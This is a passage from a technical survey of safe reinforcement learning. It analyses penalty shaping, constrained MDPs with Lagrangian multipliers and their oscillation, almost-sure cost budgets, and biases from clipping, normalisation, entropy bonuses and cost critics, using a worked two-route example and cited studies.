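Distance terms can also create loopholes. An agent penalized for every step inside the margin can reduce its total penalty by hurrying through, which may make a collision more likely. If a crash ends the episode, crashing also stops the penalties. Haque and colleagues add a second term that rewards path changes that point away from obstacles. This reward depends on the direction of each change (as a cosine) but not its length, so ten small steps away add ten times as much reward as one large step back removes. An agent with enough steps could collect reward by moving back and forth. Their arm makes only three adjustments per episode, which leaves little room for this.

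Haque and colleagues tested the distance terms in 100 simulated runs per task. Adding them to the same system cut collisions from 12% to 5% when pushing the cube and from 7% to 1% when lifting the bar. Success rose from 79% to 89% with the cube and from 90% to 98% with the bar. Haque and colleagues note that the method still gives no formal guarantee of safety.

One of the comparison methods in Haque and colleagues' study, which learns corrections to a standard motion, became nearly inactive. In ten trials on a real robot arm, it kept away from the crowded area, collided twice and never removed a bar. Haque and colleagues call this a suboptimal way of avoiding collision penalties, since the reward also favoured handling the bar. If they are right, this was a learning failure, but they do not compare the returns, which would show whether it was.

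### A penalty band against corrected actions

Penalties near a boundary did much worse in an older experiment. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained DDPG on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target inside a box and earned up to 1 per step for staying close. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls and earned 1,000 on arrival. Leaving the box or touching a wall ended the episode. Reward shaping added a penalty in a band along the boundary, −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship, to match the scale of the task reward.

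The experiments covered six widths for the band, from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten training runs for each. At every width, a significant share of the test episodes ended in a violation, and the number of violations showed no clear trend as the band widened. The best width differed from task to task. At the greatest width, the band overlapped the area where the ball's target could appear.

The alternative was a *safety layer*, a calculation that adjusts the actor's chosen action just before the agent carries it out. A small network first learns from 1,000 episodes of random actions how an action changes the distance to each boundary. If the chosen action would bring the agent too close, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that would not. DDPG with this layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on any task, and it learned faster. That count excludes the initial random episodes, which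 could themselves end in violations. The layer also depends on physics that lets the agent avoid a boundary within a few steps by changing its action.

We can learn little from this comparison about how large a penalty needs to be, because Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the band, not the size of the penalty. The violations look like learning failures, since the task rewards probably favoured safe behaviour already. An agent loses the rest of its reward if its ball leaves the box, and it never receives the reward of 1,000 if its ship hits a wall.

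On the spaceship tasks, reward shaping led to highly negative returns, which Dalal and colleagues describe as an adverse effect. The task's own reward is never negative, so these returns must include the penalty. Some of the apparent harm therefore comes from scoring the shaped agent on a harsher reward than the others. But plain DDPG did not learn these tasks either, and only DDPG with the safety layer converged.

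### When potential-based shaping made learning collapse

Potential-based shaping can go wrong too, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) found in *RECREG*. Their agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid, earns 1 for each coloured goal it reaches, and must obey a rule about what to do after entering certain cells. A finite automaton tracks, in stages, how close the agent is to breaking the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli gave each stage a potential and added the shaping term to the cost, so moving to a stage with a higher potential increases the cost.

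*Automated* shaping calculates the potentials by planning on the automaton, and gives higher values to stages closer to a violation. *Cycle-based* shaping uses the number of steps from each stage back to the starting stage. Both were tested on QL-λ, a form of Q-learning that subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, here 10. QL-λ collapsed to the safest possible policy and earned no reward with automated shaping, but both its safety and its reward improved with cycle-based shaping.

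Goodall and Belardinelli's own method, RECREG, trains a separate backup policy for safety and uses it to override risky actions. Automated shaping made RECREG's learning slightly unstable and its final policy suboptimal, but did not make it collapse. Cycle-based shaping helped RECREG too.

These results are consistent with the invariance theorem, which concerns the optimal policy and does not guarantee that a learner will find it. In the main experiments, QL-λ without shaping earned about 22 per episode in this grid and obeyed the rule in about 95% of episodes. If each violation incurs the penalty of 10 only once, its return after penalties is still about 22, compared with 0 for the inactive policy. Valid shaping cannot reverse that order, so under this assumption the collapse was a learning failure.

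Wiewiora's equivalence suggests how this could have happened. The weight of 10 also multiplies the potentials, so a stage with a potential 0.5 higher than its neighbour's starts with a handicap equal to the reward for five goals. QL-λ explores less as training goes on, and it may have settled on doing nothing before it had enough experience to correct the handicap. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves blame the sensitivity of methods like QL-λ, in which small changes to the cost can upset the balance between task and safety.

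The experiment also departs from the theorem's conditions in several ways:

- The cycle-based potential is infinite once the agent has broken the rule. Taken literally, this would make any risk of a violation infinitely costly, so the program presumably uses a finite number.
- Episodes stop after 250 steps at whatever stage the automaton has reached. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 8% of the last potential remains uncancelled.
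- RECREG's backup policy does not discount costs before a violation, but the shaping term does include a discount, so the potentials do not cancel exactly.

These departures could shift the optimum a little, but they do not explain why the two potentials had such different effects on QL-λ.

### Raising the penalty during training

Another way to avoid early inactivity is to start with a small penalty and raise it during training. An agent hits the hazard often early in training, and a large penalty may teach it to stay put before it has ever reached the goal. A small penalty lets it learn the task first. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats such schedules as one of twelve families of methods that change the reward during training.

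The optimal policy stays the same if only the potential changes. Devlin and Kudenko extended the invariance proof to potentials that vary over time. The potentials still cancel in the sum of shaping rewards as long as the agent loses the same potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered.

Changing the penalty itself can change which policy is optimal. In the two-route example, the short route stays optimal if the penalty rises from 0 to 12. If the penalty rises from 0 to 20, the long route becomes optimal once the penalty passes 15, and if the designer later lowers it to 12, the short route becomes optimal again. The optimal policy depends only on the current reward, so once the schedule ends, only the final penalty affects which policy is optimal. The earlier penalties affect which policy the agent has learned by then, and so whether it finds the new optimum.

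The schedule can still lead to inactivity if the agent stops exploring before it has completed the long route. As in the warehouse, it then stops doing the job once the short route's return turns negative, here at a penalty of 40. Even an agent that keeps exploring needs time after the penalty passes break-even to learn that the long route is better. At a penalty of 16, the long route's return is only 0.2 higher, a difference that is easy to miss when returns are noisy.

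Off-policy algorithms have a further problem, because their replay buffers may contain rewards calculated with an older, smaller penalty. Unless the program recalculates these rewards, the critic learns from a mixture of penalties. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers, learned critics and reward rescaling among the features of modern systems that complicate the theoretical guarantees.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained PPO agents in SafeLife with a side-effect penalty whose weight rose steadily from about 0.001 during training. The penalty measures how much an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to pursue an unrelated, automatically generated goal. The results depended heavily on the final weight. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much task reward as an agent without the penalty and caused just over half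 as many side effects. At 0.5, it became more cautious, and at higher final weights it stopped moving entirely, despite the low starting weight. Doing nothing incurs no penalty at any weight, so inactivity becomes more attractive as the weight rises.

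## Constraints in place of a fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, the designer decides how heavily to penalize harm and finds out after training how much harm the agent causes. With a constraint, the designer decides how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm searches for the corresponding penalty during training.

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It has a reward, a separate cost and a *cost budget* $d$, which is the largest expected total cost that the agent may incur. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the problem is

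$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

In the two-route example, the long route is safe and returns 5, while the short route returns 8 and has a 0.2 chance of a hit. Suppose the budget is an average of 0.05 hits per episode. An agent that takes the short route with probability $x$ returns $5+3x$ and expects $0.2x$ hits, so $x$ can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time, for a return of 5.75. As before, no fixed penalty makes such a mixture the only best policy, because the best choice switches from always short to always long at the break-even penalty of 15.

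### Adjusting the price during training

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to combine reward and cost in a *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\left[J_C(\pi)-d\right]$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$ is the current penalty per unit of cost. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multiplier to lower it. When the policy's cost exceeds the budget, a larger multiplier lowers $L$, so training increases the multiplier. It decreases the multiplier when the cost is under budget.

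Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the training loop, which repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates the average cost per episode, $J_C$.
3. It changes the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda+K\,(J_C-d))$, where $K$ sets the speed of adjustment.
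4. It updates the policy to earn more reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

The actor-critic version trains separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined signal would go out of date whenever the multiplier changed. It also divides the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not cause a huge update.

The table shows this loop running on the two-route example with $K=8$, assuming the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round.

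| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Hits per episode | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| 13 | 14.4 | Short | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| 14 | 15.6 | Long | 0 | −0.4 |
| 15 | 15.2 | Long | 0 | −0.4 |
| 16 | 14.8 | Short | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| 17 | 16.0 | Long | 0 | −0.4 |

From round 16 onwards, the agent takes the short route in one round out of four. The average over many rounds is the policy the designer wants, but no single round produces it, and the final policy depends on when training stops. In this example, the designer could keep the last four policies and draw one at random for each episode.

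The multiplier adapts when the designer changes the reward. If a higher step cost doubles the break-even penalty, the multiplier rises to about 30, and the agent still takes the short route a quarter of the time. But the right speed $K$ depends on the reward's units. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the correct $\lambda$ by 10, so $\lambda$ adjusts too slowly under the old settings. They fix this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part.

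A multiplier also offers some protection against inactivity. An agent that stands still is under the budget, so the multiplier falls until working is better than standing still, whereas a fixed penalty would not change. But this does not fix a failure to learn. If the agent has never completed the long route, the multiplier rises to about 40, where the short route and standing still are equally good. The agent then takes the short route a quarter of the time and otherwise stands still. It meets the budget exactly, but its return is 2 when it could be 5.75.

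### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

The mixed policy bears on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the claim that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. In a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári argues that CMDPs are an exception.

Szepesvári argues that knowing the right multiplier is not enough to solve the constrained problem with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose the right multiplier is 15, and we subtract 15 per hit from the reward. The resulting problem has a single reward, and such a problem always has an optimal policy that never randomizes. In the two-route example, the algorithm could correctly return "always short" or "always long", and neither solves the constrained problem. The mixture that does solve it is also optimal under this penalty, but so is every other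 way of choosing between the two routes.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected result. Playing only rock is therefore a best response, but only until the opponent can react. In a CMDP, the multiplier takes the place of the opponent, and the correct policy must be one against which changing the multiplier gives no advantage. With one constraint, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, which in this example is the fork.

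The same limit applies to a wider family of problems, *convex MDPs*, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This family includes CMDPs, imitating an expert, and exploring as evenly as possible. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and should use both equally often. If one door has the higher reward, the optimal policy always uses that door, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, so no fixed reward makes the even split the only optimal policy. An algorithm can still solve such problems by treating them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

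Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply by working out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They prove that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences between outcomes carry over when the same event is added before each. Goals with a cost budget can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

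*Independence* requires that if A is better than B, it stays better when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. Under the budget of 0.05, always taking the long route is better than always taking the short one, which exceeds the budget. But suppose the agent must take the long route in three episodes out of four, and the designer chooses only the route for the fourth. The designer's preference then reverses, because with the short route in the fourth episode the whole policy stays within budget and returns 5.75 instead of 5.

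*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the best mixed policy, B the long route and C the short route. A is better than B but already uses the whole budget, so mixing in even a little of C breaks the limit and makes the result worse than B. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so preferences under the constraint violate continuity.

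A well-chosen reward is enough for a designer who accepts the axioms. Such a designer counts every hit as equally bad, including the one that breaks the limit. If each hit is as bad as losing 20 units of reward, always taking the long route is right, and a fixed penalty of 20 expresses the goal completely. The axioms make a strict limit look odd as a statement of what someone values, since 0.051 hits per episode is hardly worse than 0.049. But a designer may have to meet a limit that someone else has set, and in that case, as Szepesvári points out, no fixed penalty reliably produces the best policy within it.

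Szepesvári concedes that randomizing is also hard to justify in a self-driving car, where people will want to know why the car did what it did. But policies that never randomize may earn much less return, and even checking whether one exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard.

### Why multipliers overshoot

A multiplier that starts at zero grows only after the agent has exceeded its budget. In the table, this growth takes 13 rounds, with hits at four times the permitted number. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too high, and the agent becomes overcautious. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot, where the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

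Reacting faster does not remove the problem, because the agent's best policy and the minimizing multiplier both change abruptly. The best policy jumps from the short route to the long one when the multiplier passes 15. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching jump in the multiplier. For a fixed policy with expected cost $c$, the multiplier that minimizes $L$ is zero if $c$ is below the budget and the largest permitted value if $c$ is above it. Changing the multiplier in small steps softens this jump but causes the delay.

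The speed of the multiplier's updates relative to the policy's also matters. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent should choose each action half the time. When the multiplier moved much faster than the policy, the policy settled at one half, though slowly and with some oscillation. When the policy moved much faster, it kept swinging between its extremes. Szepesvári notes that almost all papers on learning in CMDPs with two speeds make the policy the faster of the two. Stooke and colleagues confirm that convergence proofs have relied on a slow multiplier, and warn that many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

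### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues borrow their repair from *PID control*, a standard method in engineering. An ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. PID adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ K_P\,(J_C-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\ J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\right)$$

Here $I$ is the running sum of violations, which the algorithm keeps at zero or above, and $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous cost estimate. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and fades as the violation shrinks, which counteracts the lag. The derivative term responds to rising cost, so it can raise the multiplier before the agent reaches the limit. It is zero when cost falls, so it never slows an improvement. The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold the multiplier at 15 when the cost is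 exactly on budget and no longer changing.

In their experiments, a much larger $K_I$ also removed the waves, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. A proportional term damped the waves while keeping returns high. But PID has three settings to tune, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the ordinary update in practice.

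*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses *active disturbance rejection control*. A small running calculation, called an observer, estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons the controller does not model, such as noise and changes in the policy. The multiplier compensates for that drift. The method also replaces the budget with a temporary target that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly. In the two-route example, with a starting cost of 0.2 and a tightening speed of 0.1 per round, the target would be 0.16 after 10 rounds and 0.064 after 40.

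This method cut the rate of violations by up to 74% on a standard set of benchmarks. It is closer to PID than its description suggests, because substituting the observer's formula into the multiplier update gives a PID rule with linked settings that follows the moving target. The additions to PID are the gradual target and a lower bound on one of the settings. The bound depends on how strongly the unmodelled drift can vary, which a designer would normally have to guess.

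A third repair changes the policy's objective. An *augmented Lagrangian* keeps the multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on any excess over the budget. For the two-route example, the policy then maximizes

$$5+3x-\lambda\,(0.2x-0.05)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\max(0,\ 0.2x-0.05)^2$$

With $\beta=100$ and a multiplier below 15, the best policy exceeds the budget by $(15-\lambda)/100$. As the multiplier rises, the policy now moves gradually towards the mixture instead of jumping from one route to the other. With $K=8$ as before, each round closes 8% of the gap between the multiplier and 15. The excess falls to 0.001 after about 60 rounds without any overshoot, although the agent is still over budget in every one of those rounds. A quadratic penalty alone would need a weight in the thousands to reduce the excess this far.

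*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines this objective with PPO and tests it on simulated robots and a real gear assembly task. It shows that a finite $\beta$ can be enough if the multiplier is already close to its correct value. Ding, Gao and colleagues also add what they call a momentum term to the multiplier update, proportional to the latest change in cost. Since these changes add up to the current cost, the term has the same effect as the proportional term in PID.

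The last repair makes the multiplier respond gradually to violations. If we add $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ to the quantity minimized over the multiplier $\lambda$, the best multiplier for a fixed policy is $\beta\,\max(0,\ c-d)$, up to its permitted maximum. It rises steadily with the excess of the average cost $c$ over the budget $d$, but it is still zero until a violation occurs. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high return after penalties. The multiplier becomes positive when the sum of the two averages exceeds the budget. If the averages are about equal, this happens when the ordinary average reaches half the budget, and it happens earlier if the most rewarding episodes are also the most harmful.

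On a simulated four-legged robot, PPO exceeded its budget in 38.7% of updates with an ordinary multiplier and in 6.7% with this one. A variant with a fixed early threshold exceeded it in 24.8%, so starting early seems to explain only part of the gain. In theory, the smoothing means that the method finds the exact constrained optimum only if the designer sets $\beta$ from the optimal multiplier, which is the number the algorithm is supposed to find.

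### What a budget leaves open

Someone still has to define the cost and choose the budget. If the cost counts only collisions, the multiplier does not rise when the robot blocks a fire exit. If the budget is 0.2 hits per episode or more, the constraint never binds in the two-route example, so the multiplier falls to zero and the hazard-ignoring policy is the correct solution to the constrained problem. Both are optimum failures, as is a penalty set below break-even.

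A budget also can't make a poor compromise optimal. In the earlier example, where the long route had a risk of 0.15 and the agent could decline the job, no fixed penalty made the long route optimal, and neither does a budget of 0.15 hits per episode. Always taking the long route would meet that budget and return 5, but the agent gets a return of 6 by taking the short route for three jobs in four and declining the other. A designer who wants every job done needs to add a second constraint requiring it.

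Because the budget applies to an average, the risk it allows in any one episode depends on which other episodes the designer includes. Suppose half of all episodes start in a part of the building with no hazard. The agent can then take the short route half the time when it starts at the fork, and the average stays at 0.05. Adding harmless episodes has doubled the risk in the others, although the fork hasn't changed.

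The average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. One hit in every 20 episodes and 50 hits in one episode out of 1,000 both average 0.05 hits per episode. A cost that only counts hits is the same for both, even if the first is a series of scratches and the second a disaster. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found this kind of uneven risk in a double-pendulum balancing task. Agents constrained on average cost learned to focus on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. They met the budget on average, but some runs were about as unsafe as those of an agent with no constraint.

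### A limit that holds in every episode

Sootla and colleagues instead require the total cost to stay within budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. Their method adds the remaining budget, $z$, to the agent's state. Without discounting, $z$ starts at $d$ and falls by the cost of each step. While $z$ is zero or more, the agent receives the ordinary task reward. Once $z$ is negative, it receives a penalty of $n$ at every step instead. If $n$ is infinite, any policy with a finite expected return must stay within budget almost surely.

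Suppose a delivery passes two forks like the one in the two-route example, and the limit is one hit per delivery. An agent that always takes the short route returns 16 but has a 0.04 chance of two hits. If the agent cannot observe whether it has already been hit, it must take the long route at one of the forks to guarantee staying within the limit, for a return of 13. An agent that observes $z$ can take the short route first and repeat it only if it has not been hit, which returns 15.4 on average and never exceeds the limit.

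This problem has a single reward, so any ordinary algorithm can work on it without a multiplier. This is consistent with Szepesvári's result, which assumes that the states and actions stay the same, and the goal here is stricter than limiting the average. With the original budget of 0.05 hits and only one fork, a single hit breaks the limit, so the agent must always take the long route and its return falls from 5.75 to 5. If the long route carried even a tiny risk, the only acceptable policy would be to decline the job. Sootla and colleagues accept that the requirement can be too restrictive for some applications.

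In practice $n$ has to be finite, so it is a fixed penalty again. By the same break-even calculation as before, it must be large enough to outweigh what the agent gains by overspending. Sootla and colleagues found that raising $n$ from 0 to 100 in the double pendulum task reduced the number of unsafe outliers. Some outliers returned at 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems.

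A finite $n$ also means that once the agent has exceeded its budget, it receives the same penalty at every step whatever it does, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid further harm. A designer could fix this by continuing to penalize each new hit.

The evidence is necessarily weaker than "almost surely" implies. Sootla and colleagues trained with five random seeds and tested each policy in 100 episodes. Even if none of those 500 episodes had broken the limit, a violation risk of about half a percent per episode would remain plausible. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes did break the limit. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training, when the agent is still learning what uses up its budget.

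Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply the requirement to each state and give each state its own multiplier. They argue that a single multiplier tends to make the agent too cautious where it is safe and not cautious enough near hazards. There are too many states to store the multipliers separately, so a neural network has to supply them, which makes the oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier for a dangerous state may also raise it for safe states nearby, and the network may no longer output the right multiplier for a dangerous state after the agent stops visiting it. To address this, they use an augmented Lagrangian and train the network to predict a calculated target for each state's multiplier.

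## How actor-critic algorithms can miss a penalty that is large enough

A large enough penalty makes the safe policy the best one, but the agent still has to discover this from experience. In the two-route example, a penalty of 20 is above the break-even point of 15. The long route returns 5 and the short route returns $8 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$, so an agent that settles on the short route has failed to learn the best policy. The long route is better by only 1, and several common features of actor-critic algorithms can hide or reverse this difference.

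### Harm that rarely happens

Suppose the chance of a hit is only 0.02 and the designer raises the penalty to 200. The short route still returns 4 on average, but each trip now returns either 8 or −192. An agent that makes 50 short trips has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing no hits, and the short route then appears to return 8. With the original risk of 0.2 and penalty of 20, the short route looks better than the long one in 19% of 50-trip samples. Larger samples reduce this error slowly, and after 1,000 trips past the rarer hazard, the short route still looks better about 10% of the time.

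Averaged over many samples, the actor does receive the right signal. Its basic update, the *policy gradient*, changes the probability of each action in proportion to the action's estimated advantage. If the actor takes each route half the time, the fork is worth 4.5. A short trip then has an advantage of 3.5 without a hit and −196.5 with one, and the average is

$$0.98 \times 3.5 - 0.02 \times 196.5 = -0.5$$

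The long route has an advantage of +0.5. Many updates push the policy slightly towards the hazard and a few push it very strongly away, but on average they push it in the correct direction, so they are unbiased but noisy.

A run of good luck on the short route can still slow learning long after the luck ends. In a simple actor with one adjustable preference between the short and long routes, the speed of learning is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of taking the short route. If early luck raises $x$ to 0.99, the actor learns about 25 times more slowly than at 0.5, because it hardly ever tries the long route.

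### Clipping and normalisation

Programmers often limit extreme values to keep training stable, but when harm is rare, those values carry most of the information about it. Suppose the program limits every advantage to between −10 and 10. The short route's average advantage becomes $0.98 \times 3.5 - 0.02 \times 10 = 3.23$, above the long route's 0.5, so training favours the hazardous route. Only a limit above 146.5 would preserve the correct order. *Gradient clipping*, which shrinks any update longer than a set length, causes a similar bias if it mostly shrinks the updates that contain a hit.

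TRPO and PPO limit how far each batch of experience can move the policy. TRPO scales its updates to a set average change in the action probabilities, so a batch without a hit can move the policy as far as a batch with one. Batches without a hit move the policy towards the hazard, and with 20 short trips per batch, they make up 67% of all batches. If the fork is the only decision and all updates are equally large, the policy drifts towards the hazard overall. PPO can do the same when repeated passes over a batch push the policy to the edge of its permitted band. With 50 short trips per batch, only 36% of batches contain no hit, and the policy drifts away from the hazard.

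Normalising the advantages can cause a larger bias. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation of the batch's advantages. The table shows the result for batches of 25 long and 25 short trips, with a risk of 0.02 and a penalty of 200.

| Hits in the batch | Share of batches | Short route's normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
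| 0 | 60% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 31% | −0.09 |
| 2 | 8% | −0.17 |

One hit raises the standard deviation so much that the whole batch has little effect on the actor. Over all batches, the short route's normalised advantage averages about +0.56, so the actor learns to take it even though its return is lower. With the original risk of 0.2 and penalty of 20, the average is about −0.06, and the actor still learns to take the long route. For the rarer hazard, raising the penalty further hardly helps because the standard deviation rises too, but using much larger batches does.

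*Reward clipping* changes the reward itself, typically by limiting it to between −1 and 1. If the program clips the goal reward, step cost and penalty separately, the long route scores $1 - 5 = -4$ and the short route $1 - 2 - 0.2 = -1.2$. (Clipping the total reward for each step instead gives −3.5 and −0.6.) The dangerous route scores higher either way, and a penalty of 20,000 would give the same scores. If the agent can decline the job for a return of 0, declining scores higher than both routes, so clipping can also produce an inactive policy.

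Longer training will not fix the agent's failure to learn the reward the designer wrote, because the agent is correctly learning the clipped reward instead. Anyone diagnosing the problem by comparing returns has to calculate them from the original rewards, since the agent's behaviour looks right under the clipped ones.

### Entropy and the scale of the reward

Dividing every reward by the same number keeps the routes in the same order, and so looks harmless. In SAC it can matter a good deal, because the entropy bonus described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) need not shrink with the rewards. A *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. If we treat the fork as a single choice between returns of 4 and 5, the best probability of taking the short route is

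$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(5-4)/\alpha}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the short route 27% of the time. This lowers its expected return by 0.27 but adds an entropy bonus of 0.58. If the programmer divides all rewards by ten and leaves the temperature alone, the gap in return between the two routes shrinks to 0.1, and the agent takes the short route 48% of the time. The expected number of hits per trip rises from 0.054 to 0.095.

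An agent with an entropy bonus responds gradually to the penalty, unlike one that maximises return alone. A penalty of 30 lowers the share of short trips to about 5%, while a penalty of about 20.5 gives 25%, the mixture that met the budget of 0.05 hits in the previous section. A fixed penalty with an entropy bonus can therefore select a specific mixed policy, but only if the designer knows the temperature and the returns.

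If SAC counted only the entropy at the fork, the long, safe route would remain the more likely choice, and a trained agent set to always take its most likely action would choose it every time. But SAC also counts the entropy available later in the trip. Suppose the short route crosses an open floor where, on one step, four moves are equally good, while the long route is a corridor with one sensible move at each step. The open floor adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the short route's value, for a total of 5.39. The agent now takes the short, dangerous route 60% of the time, and would take it every time if set to always take its most likely action.

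*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) tests SAC and PPO on a toy problem where one range of actions leads to a good state and another leads to a worse one. SAC centred its policy on the worse range, while PPO found the better one. Separate networks that learned values without the entropy term also assigned higher values to the better actions, so SAC's entropy term caused the error.

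The bonus can also help by keeping the agent trying alternatives, which makes it less likely to give up on the long route before completing it once. In a building where the long, safe route allows more freedom of movement, the bonus would favour that route. Many versions of SAC adjust the temperature during training to keep average randomness near a target. Rescaling the rewards then matters less, but the agent must still act randomly somewhere, and randomness in dangerous places counts toward the target as much as randomness in safe ones.

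A2C and PPO often include an entropy bonus too, usually a small one. With a weight of 0.01 and a gap of 1, the bonus barely affects the choice at the fork.

### Critics that underrate harm

An actor favors actions that its critic rates well, including those rated well by mistake. Suppose five actions each have a 0.2 chance of a hit, and the critic independently estimates each chance as either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. These estimates are correct on average. But if the actor picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 0.1 unless all five are 0.3, so it averages about 0.106.

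Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result for a cost critic. If the estimate $\hat Q_c$ equals the true expected cost $Q_c$ plus noise that averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_\pi \hat Q_c(s, \pi(s))\right] \le \min_\pi Q_c(s, \pi(s))$$

The critic then uses the low estimate as a learning target for earlier states, so the error spreads backwards. Wu and colleagues argue that off-policy learning makes this worse, because stored experience comes from policies unlike the current one and the critic's errors are larger.

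An actor tends to favor actions whose value its critic overestimates, which is why TD3 and SAC use the lower of two value estimates. Applying that rule to a separate cost makes the agent underestimate danger. If the true chance of a hit on the short route is 0.2 and two cost critics estimate 0.1 and 0.3, the agent takes the short route when it uses the lower estimate and avoids it when it uses the higher one.

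| Estimate used | Chance of a hit | Estimated return of the short route | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.1 | 6 | Short |
| Average | 0.2 | 4 | Long |
| Higher | 0.3 | 2 | Long |

With a fixed penalty inside the reward, the same two errors would appear as estimated returns of 6 and 2. The agent would use the lower estimate and avoid the hazard. Copying this rule from the reward critics to the cost critics therefore makes a cautious rule reckless. Even with a fixed penalty, the rule is not always cautious. If the critics disagree more about the unfamiliar long route, with estimates of 3 and 7, the agent uses 3, and a short route correctly valued at 4 looks better.

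Researchers have measured cost underestimation in several algorithms. Wu and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of SAC on two tasks and found that its cost estimates were far below the average costs over 100 test episodes. The agent often broke its constraint. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check with 1,000 episodes per policy in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They found consistent underestimation in two on-policy algorithms: CPO, a constrained relative of TRPO, and a PID Lagrangian method that uses PPO's clipping.

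This problem seems especially important when costs are rare. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an extension of SAC that tries to keep exploration within a cost budget. Its exploration rule takes effect when raising reward and lowering cost would require changing an action in conflicting directions. In robot-running tasks, where exceeding a speed limit has an immediate cost, exploration still raised costs during training, but the rule kept them within the budget. In navigation tasks with scattered hazards, such conflicts arose in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so the rule made little difference. The critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents broke the constraint in both training and tests. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, not exploration, is the main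 bottleneck when costs are rare.

Underestimating cost does further damage when the algorithm adjusts a multiplier. Wu and colleagues point out that errors in estimated reward may be harmless if they don't change how the actions rank, but a multiplier depends on whether cost is above or below a fixed budget. If the budget is 0.05, the true cost 0.06 and the estimate 0.04, the multiplier falls when it should rise. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a multiplier that is too weak lets the policy keep sampling actions with high reward and high cost.

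### Making the cost critic cautious

The most direct remedy is to overestimate cost on purpose. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics from different starting weights and use

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

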